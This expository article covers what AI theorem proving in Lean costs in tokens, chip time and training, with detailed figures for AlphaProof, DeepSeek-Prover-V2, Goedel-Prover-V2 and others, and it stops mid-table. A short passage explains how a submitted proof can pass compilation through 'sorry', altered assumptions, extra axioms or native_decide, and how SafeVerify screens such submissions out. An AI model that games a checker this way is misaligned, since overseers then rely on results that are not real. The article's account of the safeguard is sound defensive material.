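# The compute cost of AI theorem proving and proof search

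## What a machine-made proof is and how its cost is counted

Automated theorem proving uses computers to find proofs of mathematical statements. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. The leading systems now rely on large language models, which write each proof as computer code that a small, trusted program then checks step by step. Engineers also use automated theorem proving to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must or must not do. Guaranteed-safe AI, the proposal to deploy AI systems only with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a safety specification, would depend on it too. The cost of the computing needed to find proofs limits how much people can prove.

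Researchers check proofs by machine because language models make mistakes. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's proof in ordinary prose can hide subtle logical errors, so an expert has to review it, which is expensive. An error in an unreviewed intermediate step can also undermine everything that follows it. If the proof is formal, a computer checks it line by line, and the expert only has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended claim.

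### Formal proof in Lean

Many current provers (AI systems that search for formal proofs) write in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or programs write statements and proofs as code that a computer can check mechanically. The following very small theorem is adapted from an example in the instructions that Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave their prover in *h1*.

```
theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
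  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => omega
```

The first line states the theorem, that n + 0 equals n for every natural number n. The word `by` opens the proof, which is a series of tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one step of a proof and leaves a new list of goals to prove. The only goal at the start is the theorem itself. The tactic `induction` replaces it with two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and n + 1 + 0 = n + 1 under the assumption, named `ih`, that the claim holds for n. The tactic `rfl` closes the first goal because both sides compute to the same number. The tactic `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, closes the second. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. `omega` can also prove the whole theorem alone, in one line, and much of a prover's skill is in finding such shortcuts.

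Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems in Lean. A prover can cite a Mathlib lemma in a few characters, but if it doesn't find the lemma, it has to use compute to prove it again. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes clustered in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is mature.

The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so a prover can sketch an argument, compile the file, see which goals remain and prove them one at a time. A general language model does this through a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, feedback and a rule for when to stop.

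A tactic is a program and may contain bugs, so Lean passes whatever the tactics produce to its kernel, the small part of the system that checks each logical step and accepts or rejects it. Because of this check, nobody needs to trust the tactics or the AI system that chose them. The kernel's compute is counted separately.

A file can compile without proving the intended theorem. It may contain a `sorry`, alter the assumptions or add an axiom that makes the problem trivial. To prevent this, Moalla and colleagues use SafeVerify, which compares each submission with the original statement, permits only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the new material through the kernel. These checks affect the cost per proof because they change how many proofs are counted. When the same researchers screened the output of AxProverBase, an earlier harness, they removed 35 proofs across nine runs that used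 `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel.

The kernel also cannot check whether a statement matches what its writer meant. In a public collection of formalised conjectures, one variant of the Poincaré conjecture was missing a hypothesis, which made it false as written, and h1, the harness built by Moalla and colleagues, disproved it. The disproof was valid but had no bearing on the real conjecture. Anyone who counts accepted proofs without rereading the statements will count some results like this.

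### Tokens and chip time

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at roughly four characters of English. They charge mainly for three kinds of token. Uncached input is text the model reads for the first time. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and stored, which the model can reread at a steep discount. Output is everything the model writes, including the reasoning before its answer. Some providers also charge for putting text into the cache.

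The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, as those pages stood in late November 2026. The Gemini price applies from 1 December.

| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
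| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

Smaller models cost much less. OpenAI charges a quarter of the Astra rates for GPT-6.2 Sol. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moalla and colleagues used a reference price from April 2026 of $0.14 for input, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output. An output token from Astra costs about 140 times as much as one from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a prover built on the cheaper model can make many more failed attempts for the same money.

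Output tokens also cost far more than cached input tokens, by a factor of 100 for Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon and 200 for Fable 5.2. The price of cached input matters for proof search because a harness sends the model its whole transcript again at every turn. If a session runs for 50 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 100,000 on the last. That adds up to 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. On Fable 5.2, reading them costs $20.40 without a cache. With a cache, it costs about $1.30, made up of $0.80 for the new tokens and $0.49 for rereading the old ones, before any surcharge for writing to the cache. The cost of running the same model on the same theorem can therefore vary widely depending on how the harness uses the cache.

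Dollar cost is an imperfect measure of computing. Moalla and colleagues would have preferred to compare the number of arithmetic operations, but the makers of closed models rarely disclose the information needed to calculate it. The researchers instead multiply recorded tokens by a fixed price list, and note that the result measures usage at those prices and may differ from what anybody paid. Prices can also change while the computing stays the same. Until 30 November 2026, Google Cloud credited back half of what customers spent on Gemini 4 Carbon, so an identical search cost twice as much the next day. Anthropic takes 50% off for work submitted in batches that can wait. That discount suits a prover that writes whole proofs at once better than one that needs feedback from Lean before every step.

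Some laboratories run provers on their own hardware and report chip time, usually in TPU-hours or TPU-days (one Google AI chip running for an hour or a day). The work on AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for research mathematics, provides a rate for converting these units to dollars. Nexus can call an older prover, AlphaProof, as a tool, and in May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues put AlphaProof's cost at about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, per problem. That works out to about $2.18 per TPU-hour, or about $52 per TPU-day.

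That rate looks sound for the v6e chip, which is also sold as Trillium, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*. *KI-Chips*, a report from the German technology news site heise, says that when Google began renting out Trillium chips in Europe, it charged $2.97 per chip-hour on demand and $2.08 with a one-year commitment. The derived rate is between these two prices, closer to the lower one.

The $2.18 hourly rate is only an approximation for older chips. heise lists a peak speed of 918 teraflops (trillion operations per second) for the v6e and 197 for its predecessor, the v5e. If price were proportional to peak speed, an hour on a v5e would cost about $0.47, and the $2.18 rate would overstate it more than fourfold. Real rental prices may not follow speed that closely. Dollar figures converted from older TPU counts are therefore accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

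### The cost equation and three ways to quote it

The full cost of a proof has a part that the prover's builders pay once and a part that recurs with each search:

all-in cost per proof = T / N + (M + C) / A

Here T is the cost of training the prover and N is the number of proofs it produces in its lifetime. M is the spending on the model over all attempts, successful or not, C is the cost of checking, and A is the number of proofs that the checker accepts. The two denominators differ because training serves every proof the prover produces, while M, C and A belong to one campaign. A training run of $1 million adds $1,000 to each proof if the prover produces a thousand proofs, and $1 if it produces a million. For someone who rents a general model by the token, T is zero, since the maker recovers its training costs through the price. The equation leaves out the human labour of writing the formal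 statements and choosing which problems are worth trying.

In this invented example, failed attempts account for most of the cost. A prover attempts 100 theorems with a cost cap of $4 per theorem. It proves 40 at an average of $1.50 each and spends the full $4 on each of the 60 it fails to prove. The successes cost $60 and the failures $240, for a total of $300. If training and checking are counted as zero, these results give three correct cost figures.

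| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success | $60 / 40 | $1.50 |
| Cost per theorem tried | $300 / 100 | $3.00 |
| All-in cost per proof | $300 / 40 | $7.50 |

The spread depends on the success rate. If p is the share of theorems proved, s is the cost per success, B is the cap, and every failure uses up the cap, then the all-in cost per proof is s + B(1 − p)/p. With s and B as above, a prover that succeeds on 90% of theorems costs $1.94 per proof, about 1.3 times its cost per success. At a success rate of 10%, it costs $37.50 per proof, 25 times its cost per success, and nearly all of that is spent on failures. The choice of measure therefore matters most on hard benchmarks.

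Published figures use all three measures, but the measure is often not stated. Moalla and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing systems on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, stated in Lean. Goedel-Architect's developers reported a total of $294 for a campaign, which is $0.44 per theorem tried, or about $0.58 for each of the roughly 508 theorems proved. The figure for Humanfia is a cost per benchmark problem. For Aleph Prover's early results, the developer quoted $23 per successful problem over the first 500 proofs. It is unclear whether that includes anything spent on the 160 theorems Aleph had not yet proved. Numina-Lean-Agent's developers reported only a budget cap.

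The choice of which attempts to count can change the reported cost even within one set of experiments. On the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 proved every theorem at $29.01 per problem, counting only the successful attempts out of six. With four attempts at each theorem, all of them counted, it also proved all twelve, at $105.82 per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise report the cost per proven problem, but they acknowledge that this leaves out much of the cost of discovery, since they had to search through 353 problems to find the few that their system could solve.

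### Attempts and pass@k

Provers are partly random, so a second attempt at the same theorem may succeed where the first failed. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts yields an accepted proof. If a single attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A theorem with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of 65% and a pass@32 of about 97%. If a theorem is beyond the prover's ability, p is zero and more attempts only use more compute. The pass@k of a benchmark is the average over its theorems, so it tends to climb quickly at first, as the prover succeeds on theorems it had missed by chance, and then flatten.

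The number of attempts, k, is a fair measure of effort when each attempt is a single call to a model that writes out a whole proof. In other systems, an attempt can be a long session of repairs or a chain of separate stages. Goedel-Architect counts up to 16 revisions of a proof plan as one attempt, and AxProverBase counts up to 50 rounds of work by the model, yet both report the result as pass@1. Moalla and colleagues let a single attempt run until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Their longest successful attempts reached 95 hours of active work, 1,123 rounds in which a model summarised progress and started afresh, and 7,124 lines of proof, though not necessarily all in the same attempt.

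A low k therefore doesn't show that a proof took little computing. Goedel-Architect reports a baseline in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a plain tool-using setup, solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample of PutnamBench at pass@32. In h1, the same model solved 89% of the full benchmark at pass@1. The second result is clearly better, but k doesn't show which used more computing per theorem, and no cost was published for the first.

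Moalla and colleagues avoid the difficulty by fixing the money instead of the number of attempts. They set a cap of B dollars per theorem and count the theorems that get an accepted proof within it. They also average the cost over all theorems, including failures, counting at most B dollars for each. Varying B gives a curve of theorems solved against dollars spent. At any point on the curve, dividing the average cost per theorem by the share of theorems solved gives a cost per proof that includes failed attempts but excludes training and checking.

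## Training a prover: the cost before the first proof

Published compute figures for provers usually cover the search but leave out T, the compute used in training. Most builders have not disclosed T. Google DeepMind has disclosed part of it for AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives the chip time for three of the four training stages.

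### AlphaProof, stage by stage

AlphaProof combines a search program with a neural network of 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes the open goals in an unfinished Lean proof and outputs tactics to try next, along with an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take. The search program runs the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to choose which line of proof to extend.

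The first stage was pre-training, in which the network learned to predict missing text in about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics. This took 3 million steps, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. The network went through the collection about 50 times, processing about 15 trillion tokens. The researchers don't give the chip time for this stage, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives at most 2.7 × 10^23 operations. The true number is lower because each parameter handled only some of the tokens. A v6e chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 8,500 days for the maximum, so pre-training probably cost less than $450,000.

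The researchers then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 examples from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example pairs a proof state with the tactic used there. The network learned Lean's syntax from these examples and began to estimate how long a proof would be. Fine-tuning took only about 10 TPU-days, or roughly $520.

The next stage needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a translator. They started with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, and about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. They then had the model translate problems that experts had already formalised, and used a low-compute version of AlphaProof to try to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Translations proved equivalent were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The finished translator got 60% of a sample of 50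 olympiad problems right at the first attempt. Mistranslations were still usable, because a prover can try to prove or disprove any formal statement. The researchers kept several translations of each problem and reran the process as the translator improved. This turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements. It took about 100,000 TPU-days, which works out to a cost of 6.5 cents per statement.

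The last stage was the main reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a reward tells the system how well each attempt went. In AlphaProof's case, one attempt went like this:

1. A scheduling program picked a statement and decided at random whether to ask for a proof or a disproof.
2. AlphaProof searched for one, with an initial budget of 250 search steps. The budget grew with repeated failures, up to a limit of 16,000.
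3. Lean checked the result. Each tactic carried a reward of −1, so a shorter proof scored higher than a longer one.
4. If Lean accepted the proof or disproof, its steps went into a store of training examples. Failed attempts did not.
5. The learner, the program that updates the network, drew batches of 4,096 examples from this store and from Mathlib. It made about 1 million such updates.

The scheduler prioritised statements that AlphaProof had not yet tried or could prove only some of the time. It retired statements that AlphaProof had disproved, and rarely returned to those that AlphaProof could prove every time or had tried but never proved. This affects compute use because an attempt with no chance of success takes up chip time without adding training examples.

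Hubert and colleagues put AlphaProof's main training run at about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. This confirms the figure usually quoted for AlphaProof's training, but it is less than half of the disclosed total, because translating the problems took even more compute.

| Stage | Material | TPU-days | Cost at $2.18 per TPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 300 billion tokens, read about 50 times | Not published; about 8,500 at most by the estimate above | Under $450,000 |
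| Fine-tuning | 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | 10 | $520 |
| Translation into Lean | 1 million problems, 80 million statements | 100,000 | $5.2 million |
| Main reinforcement learning | 1 million learner steps | 80,000 | $4.2 million |

### Spreading the cost over proofs

The main run took 80,000 TPU-days, or 1.92 million TPU-hours, which comes to about $4.2 million at $2.18 per TPU-hour. That rate fits well because Hubert and colleagues measure the run in v6e chips. Adding fine-tuning and translation brings the total to $9.4 million. The next table shows both sums divided by N, the number of proofs.

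| Proofs produced (N) | Main run only | With fine-tuning and translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,200 | $9,400 |
| 100,000 | $42 | $94 |
| 10 million | $0.42 | $0.94 |

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of running AlphaProof at about $60 per problem. AlphaProof would have to produce about 157,000 proofs before its training cost per proof fell to that level. A prover run only on benchmarks will not get near this number, since PutnamBench has only 672 problems, so training will account for most of its total cost. If a prover worked through millions of proof obligations (the statements that engineers must prove before a program counts as verified), its training cost per proof would be negligible.

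AlphaProof also proved or disproved millions of statements as training exercises. Many were mistranslated, and nobody needed the proofs for anything else, so they don't count towards N. Including them would make the training compute per proof look very small.

The $9.4 million excludes staff costs, and the *Nature* paper has 39 authors, besides the experts who formalised problems by hand. It also excludes the training of Gemini 1.5 Pro and any main runs that the team abandoned. Few groups publish the cost of their failed experiments, but *LeAct* (2026), a study of training language models to play games such as Liar's Dice, reports it in GPU-hours. The experiments in the paper took about 1,500 GPU-hours, while the whole project, including failed experiments and searches for good settings, took about 5,000. AlphaProof's ratio may differ, but at the same ratio $9.4 million would become about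 $31 million. On the other hand, $2.18 is close to a rental price, and Google probably pays less because it owns its chips.

Cheaper search later partly offsets the cost of training. AlphaProof's final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not do even with vastly more steps. T and M, the spending on search, are therefore linked, and spending less on training may make every proof more expensive.

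### Provers built on existing models

Hubert and colleagues think training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. Other developers have used less compute by starting from a pretrained language model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its prover from its own general model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes how the researchers first had DeepSeek-V3 break hard theorems into subgoals. The model planned each proof in prose and wrote the plan in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof of each subgoal. To save compute, the researchers used a prover with 7 billion parameters to try to prove the subgoals one at a time. When this smaller prover had proved every subgoal of a theorem that it could not prove whole, they joined the proofs and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. This produced only hundreds of examples,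 but they showed how an informal plan turns into a formal proof.

The team collected many more proofs by expert iteration. In each round, the current prover attempted problems that were still unsolved, and the researchers added every proof that Lean accepted to the next version's training data. They fine-tuned the 671-billion-parameter model on both sets of examples and then applied reinforcement learning. In each iteration of reinforcement learning, the model generated 32 complete proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and early in the run the researchers also penalised proofs that dropped the planned steps. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the large model's output and applied the same reinforcement learning.

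One iteration could generate up to 268 million tokens (8,192 proofs of at most 32,768 tokens each). Ren and colleagues' account of the training gives neither the number of iterations nor the GPU-hours, so the total compute cannot be worked out from it. Kripner and Straka (2026) estimated the total at around 10^25 operations in *NanoProof*, which compares training compute across provers. AlphaProof's 180,000 TPU-days would come to 1.4 × 10^25 operations if every chip were a v6e running at peak speed. These figures are too rough to show which prover used more compute.

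In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used less compute. They started from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (with 8 and 32 billion parameters), and used DeepSeek's finished provers to write the first training proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 therefore benefits from DeepSeek's training, but its budget doesn't include the compute for that training. The team then added examples of failed proofs and their repairs, along with new problems at the limit of the model's ability. Finally, they ran a single pass of reinforcement learning over about 46,000 inputs for the small model and 67,000 for the large one.

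Lin and colleagues do not report a total either, but they mention using 144 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to generate repair examples with DeepSeek's largest prover. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, gives Amazon's September 2026 list price as $6.88 per H100-hour. At that price, 144 chips cost about $24,000 a day, but the number of days they ran is not public.

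The later paper *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) gives an idea of what the reinforcement learning might have cost. In that paper, one pass over about 21,800 problems, with eight attempts at each, takes an estimated 400 H100-hours, or about $2,750 at Amazon's price. If compute grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the pass for the larger Goedel model would take about 1,230 H100-hours and cost $8,500. A bigger model or longer proofs could make it several times more expensive. The paper also tests a learned evaluator that predicts Lean's feedback, which cuts the 400-hour pass to about 270 hours. Training the evaluators took 740 hours, however, so it would take about six passes to save that much time.

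Reinforcement learning can take even less computing than this. The experiments in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) took less than a day on four A6000 workstation GPUs, starting from an existing prover. Kripner and Straka trained a small prover of AlphaProof's general type from scratch. By their comparison, it took about a ninetieth of the computing used for HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system that took 1,260 days on a single A100 chip or the equivalent, which works out to about 14 A100-days. Their prover is open and reproducible but much weaker than AlphaProof.

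*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes in detail how ByteDance trained its prover, but does not report the compute used. ByteDance started from its previous prover, taught it to use Lean and a Mathlib search tool, and then ran about 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 for a failure. Before the run, it removed problems that the model already proved easily and problems that it could not prove at all. During the run, the average attempt shrank by about 40%, from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, while the share of training problems proved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. This is the clearest published case of training that reduces the compute needed for search, but without a figure for the training compute, T, nobody outside ByteDance can tell how soon the savings offset it.

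In these cheaper pipelines, generating examples can be a large expense. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to produce most of its training set of 33.7 billion tokens. This took 23,040 hours on H200 chips, worth about $122,000 to $146,000 at rental prices. That is under 2% of AlphaProof's $9.4 million, but a fair comparison would add the cost of training and of the models Zhu and colleagues started from.

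Smaller successors also limit N. Within about four months of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's release, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel model overtook DeepSeek's largest prover on MiniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, with the same number of attempts. Users then had little reason to keep running the older, larger model, so its developers had only a short time to spread its training compute over proofs.

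### When a general model does the proving

Zhu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash itself as a prover. With access to Lean and a Mathlib search tool, it scored higher on all five main benchmarks than every trained prover in the comparison, including those they had trained on its output. Anyone who uses a general model this way pays for its training only through the token price, so T is zero.

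Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model, which processes 1,000 trillion tokens before the company retires it. Training then costs $1 per million tokens, so the share for a proof that takes 3 million tokens is $3. People who use the model for other work, such as writing software or answering letters, pay for nearly all the rest.

The main argument against counting training separately is that it would count the same cost twice. If the token price already includes $1 per million tokens for training, adding another $3 for training to the cost of the proof is an error. The company would also have trained the model even if nobody had wanted proofs, so one more proof causes no more training. Dividing the training cost among uses is also partly arbitrary. Dividing by tokens gives a different answer from dividing by revenue, because users pay much less for a cached input token than for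 an output token.

The argument for counting training is that the price of tokens may not cover their full cost. A company may sell tokens cheaply to win customers, leaving its investors to pay for part of each proof. The gap could be wider for downloadable models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, since any hosting company can sell access without having paid for the training, and competition between hosts can push the price down towards the cost of running the chips. An estimate of how much computing society uses for proofs, rather than what customers pay, would then have to include a share of the training.

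Fairness is another reason to count general training. A table that lists $9.4 million for training AlphaProof and nothing for training a general model makes the general model look better than it is. Leaving out general training also makes most trained provers look better than they are. Kripner and Straka point out that provers fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, an open general model, report budgets that exclude its pre-training, which took on the order of 10^24 operations. That would cost more than $1 million on v6e chips running at 40% of peak speed. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 also depend on general models, and even AlphaProof needed one to translate its problems. A comparison should treat general training the same way for general models and trained provers. *AIProver* does so by leaving it out, using token prices for general models and the rental value of the GPUs for a model run locally.

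Leaving out the training cost is right for somebody choosing between two existing provers, because their choice can't change it. For somebody deciding whether to train a prover or rent a general model, the cost of the new training counts in full. If a proof costs g dollars with the general model and t dollars with the trained prover, and both can prove the same theorems, training pays for itself once the number of proofs, N, exceeds T / (g − t), where T is the cost of the new training. At AlphaProof's $9.4 million and a saving of $10 per proof, that takes 940,000 proofs. daVinci-Prover's data cost far less, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is already so cheap that replacing it with a small model can save little. If the saving were ten cents per proof, the data alone would take between 1.2 and 1.5 million proofs to pay off.

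## Proof search with specially trained provers

Each search with a trained prover uses more compute, whether or not it finds a proof. The prover can use this compute in three main ways: building a proof one tactic at a time, writing many complete proof attempts and keeping any that compile, or continuing to train on variants of the theorem. With each method, the compute needed to prove one more theorem rises steeply once the prover has proved the easier ones.

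### Tree search over tactics

A tree search starts from the theorem, tries tactics one at a time and keeps every partial proof that Lean accepts. AlphaProof works this way, with settings that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement. It repeats this cycle:

1. The search program picks an unproved goal somewhere in the tree.
2. The network reads the goal and proposes six tactics.
3. Lean runs the tactics. It rejects some of them. Each of the others either closes the goal or leaves new goals, which join the tree.
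4. The network estimates how many more steps each new goal needs. The program passes the estimates back up the tree and uses them to pick the next goal.

Suppose Lean rejects four of the six tactics. The fifth leaves one goal, which the network estimates will take twelve more steps to prove. The sixth leaves two goals, with estimates of three and four steps. The program will probably follow the sixth tactic first, but it needs a proof of both goals, so the branch fails if either is false. Because the estimates can also be wrong, the program gives a bonus to branches it has seldom visited and generates more tactics for goals it keeps returning to.

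Each tactic is short, so the network writes little text per step. In AlphaProof's fine-tuning examples, a tactic had at most 64 tokens. Lean's workload is much larger, since a search of 1,000 steps can involve running tactics up to 6,000 times. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, puts 1,000 steps of a slightly improved AlphaProof at about 0.05 TPU-hours, or 11 cents at $2.18 per TPU-hour. At that rate, 12 TPU-hours cover about 240,000 steps and up to 1.4 million tactic runs. TPU-hours don't include time on the ordinary processors that run Lean.

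### Sampling whole proofs

In whole-proof sampling, the model writes a complete proof from the theorem statement, and Lean compiles it once. If Lean rejects the proof, the model starts again from the statement, without any information about the error. The method is simple to run because the attempts are independent and many chips can work on them at the same time.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows what this method could achieve in April 2025. Ren and colleagues tested it on the 244 test theorems of MiniF2F, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. The model averaged 6,752 tokens per attempt when it reasoned in prose before writing the proof, and 762 when it wrote the proof directly. The table gives the results for the 671-billion-parameter version. Its token counts are these averages multiplied by k, the number of attempts per theorem, so they are upper limits for theorems that the model proved early.

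| Attempts per theorem (k) | Proved with reasoning | Tokens per theorem | Proved without reasoning | Tokens per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 6,800 | 59.5% | 760 |
| 32 | 82.4% | 216,000 | 73.8% | 24,000 |
| 1,024 | 86.6% | 6.9 million | 76.7% | 780,000 |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 55 million | 78.3% | 6.2 million |

In reasoning mode, the first 31 extra attempts per theorem added 20.5 percentage points, the next 992 added 4.2, and the last 7,168 added 2.3. If only theorems still without a proof get more attempts, going from 1 attempt to 32 takes at most about 58 attempts for each further theorem proved. Going from 32 to 1,024 takes about 4,200, and going from 1,024 to 8,192 takes about 42,000, or some 280 million tokens. The token figure is probably an underestimate, since attempts on hard theorems are likely to be longer than average.

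Returns from further attempts fall because the prover has only a tiny chance, or none, of proving the theorems still unsolved after 1,024 attempts. If its chance of proving a theorem is 1 in 5,000 per attempt, pass@1024 is 19% and pass@8192 is 81%. Some of the unsolved theorems may be impossible to prove, because several MiniF2F statements are false as formalised.

On the harder PutnamBench, the same model proved 22 of 658 problems with 32 attempts per problem, 33 with 128 and 49 with 1,024. Each doubling of the attempts added about five problems, so each additional five took about twice as much compute as the previous five.

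Improving the quality of each attempt helped more than adding attempts. With reasoning, 32 attempts proved more of MiniF2F than 8,192 attempts without it, using about a twenty-ninth of the tokens. A larger model also needed fewer attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version needed 8,192 attempts to reach 82.0%, while the large version reached 82.4% with 32. Even if all 671 billion parameters were used for every token, the large model would have needed only a little over half as much arithmetic as the small one. At very small token budgets, attempts without reasoning can do better. One attempt with reasoning proves 61.9% and uses as many tokens as nine without it. Those nine would probably prove more, since a single one already proves 59.5%.

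Tree search and whole-proof sampling put the load on different hardware. A tree search calls Lean after every tactic, which is at most a few dozen tokens, while a sampler calls Lean once per proof, after thousands of tokens. BFS-Prover, an earlier tree-search system with 7 billion parameters, proved 70.8% of MiniF2F with a budget of 2,048 × 2 × 600, or about 2.5 million tactics per theorem. At ten tokens per tactic, that full budget would come to about 25 million tokens. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model proved 75.6% with 32 calls to Lean and about 144,000 tokens per theorem. The two models had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search method, but it helps explain why many developers turned to whole proofs in 2025.

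### Test-time reinforcement learning

Neither method changes the network during the search. If the network has never learned an idea the proof needs, a longer search mostly produces more of the same failures. Test-time reinforcement learning trains the prover further on variants of the one problem it is trying to solve.

For an inequality in four variables, the variants might include the same inequality in two variables, a case where two variables are equal, and a weaker bound. The prover attempts them, Lean checks its proofs, and the learner updates the network on those that pass. The updated network can then prove harder variants, and eventually perhaps the target. In AlphaProof's version, a search starts with a budget of 125 steps, which doubles after every failure and reaches 16,000 after seven. In the main training run, the budget grew by only 17% each time and took 27 failures to reach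 that size. A quarter of the training examples come from Mathlib and the main run, probably to keep the network from losing its general skills as it specialises.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Three days later, in a thread on the Lean community's forum titled *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, Jason Rute (2024) argued that learning during the search, or test-time training, was probably a powerful part of AlphaProof. He called independent searches wasteful because nothing passes from one attempt to the next. A tree search shares the opening steps of a proof between attempts, but nothing found in one branch is used in another. Test-time training can carry a trick from any successful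 proof to every later attempt.

The drawback is that the training serves only one theorem, so N is 1. If that theorem isn't proved, all the compute, including the training, counts as part of a failed attempt.

### AlphaProof's compute ladder

Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's results at four compute budgets, the largest 360,000 times the smallest. The two smaller budgets, 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours per problem, cover only tree search. The two larger ones, 50 and 500 TPU-days, add test-time reinforcement learning. At $2.18 per TPU-hour, the four budgets cost about $0.07, $26, $2,600 and $26,000 per problem. Actual prices depend on the contract. The consultancy Redress Compliance lists the v6e chip at $2.70 an hour on demand and $1.22 with a three-year commitment, so the largest budget could cost from $14,600 to $32,400.

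The next table covers formal-IMO, a set of past olympiad problems stated in Lean. It gives the share of problems proved and, after the semicolon, the cost of each additional proof. The costs apply when each budget is used only on the problems that smaller budgets left unproved. If a budget of c dollars per problem raises the solve rate from p to q, each additional proof costs c(1 − p)/(q − p). These costs are upper limits, since some searches succeed before the budget runs out.

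| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes ($0.07) | 12 TPU-hours ($26) | 50 TPU-days ($2,600) | 500 TPU-days ($26,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 38.6%; $0.19 | 61.3%; $71 | 70.3%; $11,000 | 75.7%; $144,000 |
| Algebra | 44.8%; $0.16 | 53.1%; $174 | 67.9%; $8,300 | 72.6%; $179,000 |
| Combinatorics | 11.2%; $0.65 | 13.5%; $1,000 | 17.6%; $55,000 | 20.3%; $800,000 |

Using 360,000 times as much compute roughly doubles the solve rate in number theory. It nearly doubles the rate in combinatorics too, but that rate starts so low that four in five problems remain unproved. Proving one more combinatorics problem takes five to six times as much compute as proving one more in number theory at the two largest budgets, and about 14 times as much at 12 TPU-hours.

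An average would hide most of this increase. Stopping at 12 TPU-hours per problem would cost about $26 per number theory proof, including failed attempts. Continuing to 500 TPU-days would raise the average to about $11,600 per proof, nearly all of it spent on the 14% of problems that AlphaProof proved last and the 24% it never proved. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof used 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, which is much closer to 12 TPU-hours than to 500 TPU-days.

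The results on a test set of Putnam problems say more about the methods themselves.

| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes ($0.07) | 12 TPU-hours ($26) | 50 TPU-days ($2,600) | 500 TPU-days ($26,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

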